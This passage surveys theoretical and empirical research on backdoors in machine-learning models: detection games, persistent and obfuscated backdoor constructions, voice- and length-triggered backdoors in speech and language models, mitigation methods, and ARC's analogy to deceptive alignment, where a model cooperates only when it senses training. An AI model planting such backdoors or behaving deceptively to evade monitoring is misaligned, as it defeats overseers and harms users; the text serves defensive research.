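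A random trigger is not enough either if the attacker sees it before choosing the original function. Christiano and colleagues show this with a very simple class, in which every function answers 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. Suppose inputs are 20 bits long, which makes about a million of them, all equally likely. An attacker who already knows *x*\* can choose these two functions:

- *f* answers 1 only on *x*\*;
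- *f*\* answers 1 only on some other input, picked at random.

The original function and *f*\* give different answers on *x*\* and differ on only two inputs in a million, so *f*\* is allowed under the rules. The attacker has removed an oddity at *x*\* instead of adding one. Whichever way the coin falls, the defender receives a function with its single 1 in a random place and an unrelated random input. The two cases are identical, so no method can win more than half the time.

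In the correct order, the attacker must choose *f* before the trigger *x*\* is drawn at random, so *x*\* almost certainly misses the one input on which *f* answers 1. To change the answer on *x*\* from 0 to 1, the attacker must then choose the function that answers 1 only on *x*\*. A defender who rejects whenever the answer is 1 therefore loses only about one game in a million.

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) studies a related game with the opposite restrictions, in which the distribution is fixed but the attacker can choose particular inputs. It calls the two definitions "a priori incomparable", so a defence that works in one game may not work in the other.

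### VC dimension and the best possible defence

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class of functions is, usually measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of inputs if it contains a function for every way of labelling them with 0s and 1s. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

Loan rules of the form "approve anyone who earns more than *t*" have VC dimension 1. For any single applicant, some values of *t* lead to approval and others to denial, but for two applicants with different incomes, no value of *t* approves the poorer one and denies the richer one. The class in the previous example also has VC dimension 1, because none of its functions outputs 1 on more than one input. According to ARC, a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of weights.

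Christiano and colleagues prove that, for a class of VC dimension *d*, the best confidence a defender with unlimited computing power can achieve is at least 1 − 15*d*ε and at most 1 − ½(*d* − 1)ε. It never falls below one half, because the defender can always guess. The defender can therefore be almost certain of winning if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*.

The upper limit comes from an attacker who picks *d* inputs that the class shatters, then makes one of them very common and gives each of the others probability ε. The attacker labels the rare inputs by coin toss to get *f*, then reverses the trigger's label to get *f*\*. The reversed label is still random, so the defender can only guess when the input is rare, which happens with probability (*d* − 1)ε.

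### Predict and vote

The defence that achieves the lower limit tries to predict what the original function would have answered:

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs and label them with the suspect function.
2. From these examples alone, predict the label of the input under suspicion.
3. Repeat the first two steps many times with fresh examples.
4. Reject if more than half of the predictions disagree with the suspect function's answer.

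The examples come from a function that may have a backdoor, but most small samples contain no input on which it differs from the original, so they lead to exactly the same predictions as the original function would. In the vote, these samples outweigh the few that do contain such an input. Larger samples would allow better predictions but would be more likely to include inputs on which the functions differ. Steve Hanneke and four co-authors had used the same kind of vote in 2022 against poisoned training data.

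Suppose a class has VC dimension 10, a backdoor changes one input in 10,000, and each prediction uses a sample of 2,000 examples. The sample includes an altered input about 18 per cent of the time. When it does not, the best general prediction method, published by David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth in 1994, is wrong on a random input at most 0.5 per cent of the time. With 2,000 votes, the proof limits false alarms to about 1 per cent and missed triggers to about 2 per cent, so the defender wins at least 98.5 per cent of games. No defender could guarantee more than 99.96 per cent.

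Kaneko's defender needed labelled triggers to reconstruct a poisoned backdoor's rule, but this one needs only ordinary inputs and the suspect model itself.

The amount of data and training required grows quickly for neural networks. If a network has ten million weights and we take that as its VC dimension, a guarantee of 99 per cent requires the backdoor to affect at most one input in 15 billion. Each vote would then need three billion examples, and the proof requires roughly 900 votes, each from a newly trained network. The defender could keep these networks to check later inputs. Networks often learn from far fewer examples than VC theory requires, which would also reduce the number the defence needs.

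Christiano and colleagues also give a defence that does not learn from examples. The defender draws a random function from the class, strongly favouring those that rarely disagree with the suspect one, and rejects the input if the two functions give different answers on it. A function's weight falls by a factor of *e*, about 2.7, for every additional fraction ε of inputs on which it disagrees. Because *f* and *f*\* disagree on so few inputs, replacing one with the other changes each function's chance of selection by a factor of at most *e*², about 7.4. So if a draw centred on *f* is rarely wrong on the trigger, a draw centred on *f*\* is rarely wrong either. The guarantee is weaker by a logarithmic factor, but the defender needs only one draw. For a neural network, making small random changes to the weights might be a practical approximation, and it takes much less computation than retraining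 from scratch.

### Defenders with limited time

The 1994 prediction method takes exponential time, so these results do not show what a real defender can do. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time method achieves any desired confidence once ε is below some fixed polynomial limit.

The standard definition of efficient learning is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. A class is efficiently PAC learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can take random labelled examples of any function in the class and, with high probability, produce a rule that is wrong on only a small fraction of inputs. Every such class is efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the learning algorithm to make the predictions in the vote.

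A class of functions can be defendable even if no efficient algorithm can learn it. One example is a class of 2ⁿ functions, each with its own key, whose outputs are all set by independent coin tosses. No efficient algorithm can learn such a function from examples. But any two of these functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no function close enough to *f* to use as *f*\*, and the defender wins by accepting every time.

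Christiano and colleagues then change the class so that the attacker can always find a backdoor. Each function may now have one exception, an input whose answer the function's description specifies separately. The attacker can make the trigger the exception, but the defender can read the description and check whether the suspicious input is the exception. The functions are still impossible to learn efficiently.

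Christiano and colleagues admit that the example is artificial. Storing so many coin tosses would also take exponential space, so their proof instead lets everyone consult a random oracle, a shared source of random answers. They conjecture that ordinary programs could replace the oracle if one-way functions exist. They give no natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. They suggest Boolean circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of *n* as a candidate, but leave open whether these are defendable.

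### Hiding one changed answer in a circuit

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, efficient defence is impossible in general for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which can express practically anything a neural network can. Here the attacker uses obfuscation to keep a defender who is looking at the trigger from recognising it, whereas Kalavasis and colleagues used it to hide that a model had a backdoor.

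The proof requires a puncturable pseudorandom function. A pseudorandom function has a secret key, and its outputs look random to anyone without the key. It is puncturable if the key-holder can make a second key that computes the function on every input except one. Even someone with this punctured key cannot efficiently distinguish the function's output on that input from a random value.

The attacker's original function *f* is an obfuscated pseudorandom function. After seeing the trigger, the attacker builds *f*\* from the punctured key, adds the opposite of the correct answer for *x*\*, and obfuscates the result. The two functions differ on a single input out of 2ⁿ. To show that the defender cannot tell the two cases apart, the proof changes one into the other in three steps:

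- Start with *f* and a random input, and call the input *x*\*. This changes nothing, because the attacker chose *f* before the trigger existed.
- Replace *f* with an obfuscated circuit that contains the punctured key and the correct answer for *x*\*. The new circuit behaves exactly like *f*, so obfuscation hides the replacement.
- Reverse the stored answer. Anyone who noticed would be able to tell the missing answer from a coin toss with only the punctured key.

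Obfuscation alone cannot hide the change from *f* to *f*\*, because the two behave differently, so puncturing is also necessary. The middle circuit behaves like *f* and differs from *f*\* only in one bit, which the defender cannot check without the original key. With that key, the defender could calculate the correct answer for *x*\* and see at once whether the circuit gave it. Changing the bit produces *f*\* with its trigger, so no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing.

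In this construction, only the limit on computing time keeps the defender from detecting the trigger. For 128-bit inputs and keys, there are at most 2²⁵⁷ functions, even counting every possible single-input exception, so their VC dimension is at most 257. With ε = 2⁻¹²⁸, a defender with unlimited time could use predict-and-vote and lose fewer than one game in 10³⁴.

The theorem rules out an efficient defence that works for every circuit. Its implications for useful models are weaker, because the attacker in the proof also chooses the original function, and that function's outputs look random, so a bank would have no reason to buy the model. The construction also needs obfuscation that is still impractical.

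### A defence that costs one evaluation

A decision tree is a much simpler model. It tests one bit of the input at a time and goes left or right depending on the bit's value, until it reaches a leaf that gives the output. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached after testing *k* different bits receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them.

Christiano and colleagues found that, for a decision tree, the defender only has to count the decisions on the input's path to a leaf and reject the input if there are too many.

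For a tree with at most 1,000 leaves and a confidence of 99 per cent, the rule is to reject an input if its leaf receives no more than one input in 100,000, which means the leaf is at depth 17 or more. The theorem requires the backdoor to change less than one input in ten billion. False alarms are rare because 1,000 leaves of this size together cover at most 1 per cent of all inputs.

The backdoored tree must have a deep leaf. The original and backdoored trees disagree on every input that reaches the trigger's leaf in both, so fewer than one input in ten billion can do so. If the input bits are independent, this fraction is at least the product of the fractions reaching each leaf. Because the trigger is random, its leaf in the original tree nearly always receives more than one input in 100,000. Its leaf in the backdoored tree must then receive fewer than one in 100,000, so the defender rejects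 the trigger.

The defence needs no examples and takes about as long as running the tree once, which is far less time than any learning algorithm would take. Nobody seems to know whether polynomial-size trees can be learned efficiently from uniformly random examples, although algorithms that choose their own inputs can learn them. The main weakness is the assumption that every input is equally likely, or at least that the bits are independent, since neither is true of the details on a loan application.

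Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it looks at how the model arrives at its answer. Thomas Read found a backdoor that defeats the natural extension of this defence to Boolean formulas. That extension checks whether any gate receives a combination of signals that would be very unusual for a random input.

In Read's example, the original formula outputs 1 if the last two bits are both 1. The backdoored formula also outputs 1 on the input that is all 1s except for a final 0. The obvious way to write the backdoored formula includes a part that tests whether all the earlier bits are 1, which almost never happens by chance. But an equivalent version spreads the test over many gates, and on random inputs each gate receives every possible combination of input values at least one time in eight. A defender would have to rewrite the formula before looking for anything unusual.

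### Models that misbehave only in rare circumstances

Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors because of a different concern, deceptive alignment, which is the possibility that an advanced AI system learns to cooperate when it sees signs that it is in training and stops when those signs are missing. In the talk *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton (2024) explained that current training methods improve average behaviour well but give no strong guarantee about the worst case.

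In the analogy, *D* is the training distribution, *f* is a fully cooperative model, and *f*\* is the deceptive model. The trigger is an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating, and the attacker is the training process itself. Detecting the trigger at the moment it is used suits this problem because a developer can monitor a model while it is running.

ARC argues that ε would probably be small enough for the defence to work in principle. If the deceptive and cooperative models often behaved differently during training, training would remove the deceptive behaviour. With a training set roughly proportional to the number of weights, any remaining deceptive behaviour should affect a fraction of inputs much smaller than 1/*d*.

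The constants make this less reassuring. Suppose there are 20 training examples for every weight, *d* equals the number of weights, and ε is 1/(30*d*). The deceptive behaviour would then appear in an average of two-thirds of an example across the training set, so training might never correct it. At that rate, the theorem guarantees a defender only 50 per cent success, the same as guessing, although a defender might do much better in practice.

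The random trigger is the weakest part of the analogy, as ARC acknowledges. A learning algorithm's guarantee allows it to be wrong on a small fraction of inputs, and a random trigger rarely falls into that fraction. A deceptive model would choose when to stop cooperating by reasoning about its situation. Its triggers might be the inputs that new models also get wrong, or inputs that never occur in the training distribution, which the theorem does not cover.

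In the game, the attacker starts with *f* and changes it slightly, but in real training there may also never have been a cooperative model to recover. If ordinary training tends to produce deceptive models, training new ones on the suspect model's answers may produce more of them. They would all agree with the suspect model, so the vote would accept the trigger. ARC has the same worry about other methods that favour "normal" functions, because deceptive reasoning may be the more general strategy and so look more normal.

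In other respects, training is a weaker adversary than the one in the game. It does not start from the worst possible original function, and it optimises a model to defeat a known detector only if developers reward the model for passing that detector. ARC thinks ordinary training is very unlikely to produce an obfuscated puncturable pseudorandom function, but finds it much more plausible that a network could be "punctured and obfuscated" in an informal sense, since researchers still understand little of how trained networks work. This warning is reasonable, but it does not follow from the theorem, because an efficient algorithm might be able to read a network that people cannot yet read.

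Developers who train their own model also have more information than the defender in the game. They can record the whole training process, and that record may serve the same purpose as the original key in the circuit construction. A bank that buys from a malicious trainer lacks this advantage because the trainer controls the records.

ARC proposes several variants of the game that might fit the problem better. The original function could come from training on a dataset, or the attacker could have limited computing power. The attacker could choose the trigger as long as it met some condition that takes a lot of computation to check. Another variant would let the defender see every step of the attacker's computation.

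### Research since 2024

The paper appeared in the proceedings of a theoretical computer science conference in 2025. ARC's researchers have since concentrated on trying to calculate how often a model will misbehave, without waiting for it to happen in tests, rather than on whether one input is a trigger. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Measuring its probability by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who understood this structure could measure each event separately and multiply the results, which would take about three million runs.

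The theorem about circuits still affects this work. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of ARC's researchers, published on its blog by May 2026, accepts that analysing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case if someone had obfuscated them. ARC therefore plans to follow the training process and record each new structure as it forms. In one version, an explaining program runs alongside training and takes about as long. Developers would then train the model to reduce the estimated rate of catastrophes. Because this training would optimise directly against the estimator, the estimator has to be robust to adversarial pressure.

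The closest successor to the game is mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to explain how a model produces its good results on ordinary data, then flag any input on which the result seems good for a different reason. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, set out the difficulties in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), part of a series on why he became sceptical of ARC's agenda. According to the 2026 account, nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and it is "mostly on the back burner".

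In the 2026 post *Returning to ARC*, Christiano announced a return as executive director and argued that the underlying problem had become more pressing because AI systems already know when someone is evaluating them. If researchers could explain why a model's answers are accurate in training, they might be able to predict that it tells the truth only when it believes it is being trained. Christiano thinks there is a less than even chance that finding such explanations will be about as easy as training the networks, and about a 10 per cent chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

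## Removing a backdoor without finding it

A bank that cannot tell whether its model has a backdoor, or recognise a trigger, can still try to neutralise any backdoor the model might have. Researchers call this mitigation. The bank would apply the same treatment to every model it buys, clean or not. The treatment has to leave the model accurate and cost less than training a new one.

### Retraining

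The simplest method is to train the model a little more on clean data. The bank hopes that a few passes over this data will disrupt the backdoor, with much less computation than a full training run.

Gradient descent calculates how fast the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves each weight in the direction that lowers the error. If all these rates are zero, no weight moves. In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a malicious trainer can make the rates zero in any network by rewriting it with one extra layer. The rewritten network gives the same answers as before, but gradient descent never changes it, whatever measure of error the owner uses. The researchers call this property persistence.

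One way to make a backdoor survive retraining is to run three copies of the network and add a final unit that takes a majority vote. Each copy outputs +1 or −1. A small change to one weight can affect only one copy, and the other two outvote it. A small change to one of the final unit's own weights makes no difference either, because the three votes add up to 3 or −3, far from zero. Since a small change to any single weight leaves the output the same, the gradient is zero. A signature backdoor in such a network therefore survives any number of retraining steps.

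The theorem applies to plain gradient descent on the network as delivered. An owner who reads the weights would notice three identical copies and could retrain one of them alone, using the score that copy computes before converting it to +1 or −1. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, would also change the network. An owner who never reads the weights might still wonder why retraining has no effect on the error.

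Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box backdoors can also be persistent. The cosine backdoor survives if the owner retrains only the output weights, since its key does not depend on them. Changing the first layer works better. Suppose the key has length 16 and the owner adds random noise of about 0.03 to each first-layer weight. By a rough calculation, this moves each feature of a triggered input by about half a turn in a random direction, so the key no longer reliably reverses the features. The features of an ordinary input of length 1 move by only about 0.03 of a turn. The key would then change the answer about as often as any other large shift does.

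### Measurements on ordinary backdoors

Attackers who plant a backdoor through poisoned examples have no proof that it will persist, and experiments published in 2026 gave mixed results.

The attack in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) makes a language model misbehave when its input exceeds a certain length, so the text itself can be ordinary. The attack still worked after parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which retrains only a small number of weights. According to Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see*, as few as 90 poisoned examples could plant the backdoor, which still worked about 40 per cent of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task.

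The effect of retraining speech models on clean data depended on the model. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that respond to one person's voice. When that person speaks, the model writes "I am hacked" instead of a transcript, and it transcribes other people more or less normally. The attack needed two minutes of real recordings of the target, and the team added 18 minutes of speech from a voice-cloning program. They then retrained two of the models on clean speech from the public collections VoxPopuli and VoxCeleb. The table shows how often the backdoor worked on new recordings of the target.

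| Model and target | Before retraining | After VoxPopuli | After VoxCeleb without the target | After VoxCeleb with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium, Dev Patel | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Whisper-medium, Naomi Watts | 66.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Dev Patel | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Naomi Watts | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0.0% |

Almost any retraining removed the backdoor from Whisper, which only transcribes speech. In Qwen, a language model that takes audio directly, retraining removed it completely only when the clean data included the target's voice. An owner who doesn't know who the target is cannot be sure of including it. Because they tested only two targets, Krčo and colleagues could not say why one backdoor was harder to remove than the other. In the image classifiers that Choudhary and colleagues tested, retraining nearly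 erased one backdoor but hardly affected others.

Whether a low remaining success rate is acceptable depends on what the backdoor does. Krčo and colleagues also trained speech models to add a request for a $5,000 transfer to whatever the target said, and they point out that such a backdoor has to work only once. If each attempt independently has a 40 per cent chance of success, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. If the chance per attempt is 2.3 per cent, 30 attempts give about a 50 per cent chance of at least one success.

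These researchers could measure what was left of the backdoors because they knew the triggers. An owner who cannot find a trigger has no way to check whether retraining has worked. Retraining may even make things worse. Krčo and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Gloaguen and co-authors in which fine-tuning itself activates the hidden behaviour.

### Adding noise to the input

The bank could instead leave the model unchanged and use randomised smoothing. It would make many copies of each application, add random noise to every number in each copy, run the model on all of them and take the most common answer. The noise would destroy a trigger that depends on exact values, such as a signature in the last digits.

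Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a guarantee for this method in 2019. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and a share *p* of the noisy copies of an input *x*, more than half, get the winning answer. Then the smoothed answer is the same for every input closer to *x* than

*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations below which a share *p* of the bell curve lies. With σ = 1 and *p* = 99 per cent, *R* is 2.33. The guarantee holds because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs form clouds that largely overlap. If the centres are less than *R* apart, the winning answer must keep its majority, however the model's answers are arranged. The proof assumes nothing about the model, so it applies to backdoored models too.

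In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues analysed smoothing as a defence against backdoors. The defender has to know how far a trigger can move an input, and add enough noise to cover that distance. A malicious trainer who knows how much noise the defender has chosen can design a backdoor that uses larger changes, or changes of a different kind. In the extreme case, the noise needed to neutralise the backdoor would make the model useless on clean inputs.

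The cosine backdoor shows how this can happen. Its key reverses the model's answer on practically every input, including noisy ones. Each noisy copy of the altered application therefore gets the opposite answer from the original with the same noise added, so the majority vote is reversed too. More noise doesn't help until the two sets of noisy copies overlap almost completely. By then, each application's copies split about evenly between the two answers, and the vote is little better than chance.

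Smoothing also fails if the malicious trainer corrupts the model's answers everywhere around a chosen input. It guarantees only that nearby inputs get the same smoothed answer, which may be wrong for all of them. If Snoogle wants the bank to approve a particular application, it can build a model that approves everything in the surrounding region. The model then approves nearly all the noisy copies, and the bank computes a large *R* for the wrong answer. Hardly any genuine applications fall in that region, so the model's measured accuracy stays the same. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that smoothing can work against natural adversarial examples but not against malicious backdoors. They cite work showing that an attacker can defeat smoothing by poisoning the data alone.

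Experiments with disguised voices show how an attacker can prepare for a change to the input. Krčo and colleagues ran recordings of their targets through software that makes a speaker harder to recognise. One method alters the voice but keeps its rhythm and intonation. It cut the success rate of the backdoor in Whisper to 7.3 per cent for Patel and 3.4 per cent for Watts, but the rates rose to 74.0 and 99.1 per cent when the attacker included disguised recordings in the poisoned training data. Another method generates the same words in an entirely different voice. It cut the success rate in Qwen to below 1 per cent, but the same preparation raised it to more than 84 per cent for both targets. These figures cover only recordings of the targets, so the prepared models may have been reacting to the disguise rather than the person.

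### Correcting a program with its own answers

Smoothing is vulnerable because the noisy copies stay close to an input that the attacker may have chosen. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (STOC 2025) instead query the suspect model at points spread over the whole range of inputs, where an accurate model is nearly always right, and calculate the answer they want from the results. The idea comes from 1980s work on random self-reducibility, a property of problems where anyone who can solve random cases can also solve any particular case.

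They give the example of a program *P* that adds and subtracts modulo *n*, keeping only the remainder after division by *n*. It is wrong on 15 per cent of inputs, scattered at random. To add *x* and *y*, the user draws a random number *u* and computes

*P*( *P*(*x*, +, *u*), +, *P*(*y*, −, *u*) )

The *u* cancels out, so the result is *x* + *y* if all three calls to *P* are correct. Suppose *n* is 1,000 and the user wants 417 + 256. With *u* = 802, the first call gives 417 + 802 = 1,219, which is 219 modulo 1,000. The second gives 256 − 802 = −546, which is 454 modulo 1,000. The third adds 219 and 454 to get 673, the right answer.

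All three calls are correct about 61 per cent of the time (0.85³). The user repeats the calculation with a new *u* each time and takes the majority answer. The majority is wrong about 1 per cent of the time after 101 repetitions, and about one time in ten million after 501. The method works without the user learning which inputs *P* gets wrong, even if *P* always gives a wrong answer when given 417 + 256 directly.

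A malicious programmer, however, would choose the errors deliberately rather than scatter them at random. They could make *P* wrong on every pair of numbers that adds up to 673, which is only one pair in a thousand. The third call always involves such a pair, so the correction would always fail. To resist a malicious trainer, a defender has to choose queries so that each one, taken alone, looks like a random draw from all possible inputs. A trainer who can corrupt only a few inputs then cannot know which ones to corrupt.

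### Replacing the attacker's choice

The defender cannot know what the model would have been like without a backdoor, so removing a backdoor requires defining what counts as one. Many models may be accurate enough to satisfy the bank, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues treat a backdoor as any malicious choice among them. This definition covers hidden triggers and also a secret list of people the model always rejects, which works without altering the input.

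The defender's procedure, the mitigator, replaces the attacker's choice with a "canonical" one. Let *D* be the true distribution of inputs and their correct labels, and let *f* be the suspect model. The mitigator is secure if, for every *D* in some stated family, there is a distribution *G* of clean models such that the following holds for every *f* with error at most ε₀:

- the mitigator's output has almost the same distribution as *G*, with a negligible total variation distance between them;
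- the output has error at most ε₁, except with negligible probability.

*G* may depend on *D* but not on *f*. Whatever model the attacker supplies, the bank ends up with practically the same result, and anyone who would trust a model drawn from *G* can trust the mitigator's output. A weaker version, for models that output numbers, requires the answer to every input to be within δ of the canonical answer, except with negligible probability.

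The canonical model may still make mistakes and have natural adversarial examples. The definition ensures only that the attacker did not influence them.

A global mitigator produces a whole new model, while a local mitigator returns only the canonical answer to one input, which can take much less computation. If the bank used a local mitigator, it would keep the suspect model and run the mitigator for every application.

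Both kinds require the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the bank can check with about 1/ε₀² labelled examples. The bank also has to assume that *D* belongs to the stated family, which it generally cannot check. Here the attacker may choose the input but not the distribution, almost the reverse of the game of Christiano and colleagues, where the attacker chose the distribution and the trigger was random.

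### When the right answers follow a linear formula

Suppose each input is a list of *n* numbers and the right answer is close to a linear formula, meaning a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant. The inputs are uniformly distributed over a known convex region, such as a ball. To find the answer for an input *x*\*, the local mitigator takes these steps:

1. Draw a random point *x* from the region.
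2. Draw a second point *x*′ on the line that runs from *x*\* through *x* to the edge of the region.
3. Ask the suspect model for its answers at *x* and *x*′.
4. Extend the straight line through these two answers back to *x*\* and read off its value there.
5. Repeat with new points and take the median of the results.

A linear formula changes at a constant rate along any line, so two correct answers are enough to work out a third. If *r* and *r*′ are the distances from *x*\* to the two points, the estimate is

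(1 − λ) *f*(*x*) + λ *f*(*x*′), where λ = *r*/(*r* − *r*′)

For example, let the distances be 0.99 and 0.98 and the answers 5.98 and 5.96. The answer rises by 0.02 over a distance of 0.01, or 2 per unit, so at *x*\* it must be 5.98 − 2 × 0.99 = 4.

The mitigator picks the second point, *x*′, at a distance *r*′ along the line, with probability density proportional to *r*′ⁿ⁻¹. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that *x*′, taken alone, is then distributed exactly like *x*, although both points lie on a line with *x*\*. A uniform choice along the line would not give this distribution, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface. In 100 dimensions, a random point is in the inner half of the radius with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If *x*\* is the centre, a uniform choice along the line would land there half the time, and an attacker could corrupt that inner part without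 affecting the model's accuracy.

The theorem allows the suspect model to give arbitrary answers on up to 1 per cent of inputs, so a few extrapolations will use a corrupted answer and may be far off. The mitigator discards pairs of points too close together to extrapolate from reliably, and keeps at least one pair in eight on average. At least two-thirds of the remaining extrapolations are accurate, so their median almost certainly is too.

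To reduce the chance of failure to 4e⁻ˢ, the mitigator needs at most 640*s* queries, regardless of the number of inputs, *n*. With *s* = 20, that is 12,800 queries for a chance of failure below one in a hundred million. The mitigator needs no labelled examples, whereas fitting a new linear formula takes a number of them proportional to *n*. For a formula with only 100 inputs, a few hundred labelled examples might be enough, so the bank would save little labelling.

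The method also magnifies errors. The two points are usually close together and far from *x*\*, so a small error in either answer tilts the line. In the example above, where λ is 99, changing the second answer from 5.960 to 5.961 would raise the estimate from 4 to 4.099. The theorem turns an error of at most δ/(20*n*) on most inputs into an error of at most δ on every input. With *n* = 100, an error of at most 1/2,000 on at least 99 per cent of inputs becomes an error of at most 1 on every input.

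If a bank's model predicts credit scores, the true scores must be within 0.0005 of a point of some linear formula for at least 99 per cent of applicants. The suspect model's predictions must also be that close to the true scores for at least 99 per cent of applicants. The bank could then trust every score to within one point, though the attacker can still decide where the score falls within that margin.

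An improved version removes the attacker's remaining control. It assumes that the true labels are a linear formula plus harmless symmetric noise, and uses some labelled examples to estimate the attacker's bias and subtract it. The average answer for every input is then exactly right. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also show that the error grows more slowly in this version, from δ/*n* to δ/*n*^(1/10), with about √*n* · ln *n* examples. Putting numbers into their formula shows that, with that number of examples, this holds only when *n* is above 10⁵¹, so the slower growth has no practical value.

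### Polynomials and sums of parities

The same approach works if the right answers follow a polynomial of degree *d*, which may contain squares or products of the inputs. The mitigator draws *d* + 1 points on a line through *x*\* instead of two, fits a curve through the answers, and takes its value at *x*\*. The number of queries grows only in proportion to *d*, but the error grows by a factor of 4(80*nd*²)^*d*. For 100 inputs and degree 2, the suspect model's error could be at most about one four-billionth to guarantee a final error of at most 1.

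Some growth of this kind is unavoidable if the mitigator has to recover the true polynomial. For example, one polynomial is 1 minus the squared distance from the centre of a unit ball. It equals 1 at the centre, but in 100 dimensions it is below 0.1 at 99.5 per cent of points in the ball, because nearly all of them are close to the surface. A suspect model that always outputs 0 would therefore look fairly accurate on random inputs, whether the true function was this polynomial or zero everywhere. A procedure that only queries the model could not determine whether the correct value at the centre is 1 or 0.

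For inputs made of bits, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give a global mitigator. If each bit is +1 or −1, every function of the bits is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the bits. For example, the majority of three bits equals

½*x*₁ + ½*x*₂ + ½*x*₃ − ½*x*₁*x*₂*x*₃

A function is Fourier τ-heavy if every weight in this sum is either zero or at least τ in size, so the majority function is ½-heavy. If the correct labels are close to such a function and all inputs are equally likely, the mitigator works in two stages:

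1. It queries the suspect model and uses the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, a tool from cryptography, to list the parities with large weights.
2. It throws away the model's weights, estimates new ones from fresh labelled examples, and adds up the parities with these weights.

The attacker can influence only the list, and cannot change it while keeping the model accurate. Each weight is an average over all inputs, so a model that gives a different answer on 0.1 per cent of inputs can shift a weight by at most 0.002. That is too little to make a weight of ½ small or a weight of zero large. Every sufficiently accurate model therefore leads to the same list, and so to the same result as a clean model. The total variation distance is negligible, which meets the strict version of the definition.

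This covers shallow decision trees, among other functions. For a tree of depth log₂ *n*, the best general method of learning from random examples takes about *n* to the power log₂ *n* steps, which is 64⁶, or about 69 billion, for 64 bits and depth 6. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time learning method exists, but the mitigator runs in polynomial time. However, it requires the suspect model to be wrong on at most about seven inputs in a million, a far lower error rate than that of most classifiers people buy.

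### What mitigation cannot do

These mitigators only query the suspect model, so they work just as well on an obfuscated program as on a readable one. Their limits come from the data, not from how the attacker hid the backdoor.

The mitigator must know the distribution of inputs because it has to draw queries from that distribution. The theorems assume the distribution is uniform over all bit strings or over a convex region, which is not true of loan applications.

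No mitigator can work for every distribution and still use fewer resources than training a new model. If the suspect model happens to be perfect, querying it gives the correct label of any input. In 2009 Vitaly Feldman proved that, if the distribution can be anything, such queries are hardly more useful than random labelled examples. A learner can treat a large enough random sample as if it were the whole distribution, and can then answer its own queries because it already has the label of every input in the sample.

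The correct labels must also have some structure. If a coin toss decided each label, knowing some labels would reveal nothing about the rest, and a mitigator could only look up the inputs it had seen and guess the others. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that *k* labelled examples and *q* queries to the suspect model would then help no more than about 2(*k* + *q*) labelled examples alone, so the bank might as well ignore the model.

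Queries help with some structured problems. Cryptographers believe that learning a parity from random examples with noisy labels is infeasible, but the Goldreich–Levin algorithm does it easily with queries. Mitigation is worthwhile only where queries give this kind of advantage, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues know of no general test for which distributions those are. They suggest looking for broader families that occur in real data, and for mitigators that also read the model's weights. The limits above apply only to mitigators that do not read the weights, although the obfuscated circuits of Christiano and colleagues suggest that reading them would not always help.

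None of these theorems applies to a language model. Prompts have no known distribution that a defender could draw queries from, and nobody has a formula that links the right answer to one question with the right answers to random others. A defender could ask the same question in several random wordings and take the most common answer. But this would be closer to smoothing than to self-correction, because every wording stays close to the original question and a malicious trainer could corrupt them all. Rewording would also do nothing against a backdoor that responds to the length of a conversation or the speaker's voice.

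## What an AI can certify about tampering by a rival

Suppose the bank now uses an AI system to handle loan applications, and Snoogle runs a competing system. At some point Snoogle trained the bank's AI, supplied something that went into it, or had access to its files. The bank asks its AI to inspect itself and certify that Snoogle has not tampered with it.

The published proofs concern trainers and auditors and do not mention rival AIs, so applying them here is an inference, though a small one, because the definitions already treat both parties as algorithms. There is also some evidence that an AI could tamper with a rival's model. According to ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Microsoft researchers credit an AI coding agent with discovering most of one tampering method by itself. The researchers do not report that any AI has used it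 against a competitor.

### The argument and what it assumes

If a backdoor is undetectable to efficient auditors and the bank's AI is an efficient auditor, the AI will certify backdoored and untouched models at rates that differ by a negligible amount. Its certificate should therefore not change anyone's estimate of the chance of tampering. Suppose the bank starts with an estimate of 20 per cent, and its AI certifies 95 per cent of untouched models. The AI also certifies 95 per cent of backdoored ones, so the chance of tampering is still 20 per cent after a certificate.

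The planted collisions of Bogdanov and colleagues leave the auditor a small advantage, about 0.1 in the earlier example. The AI might then certify only 85 per cent of backdoored models, and a certificate would lower the estimated chance of tampering from 20 to about 18 per cent.

The argument has five premises:

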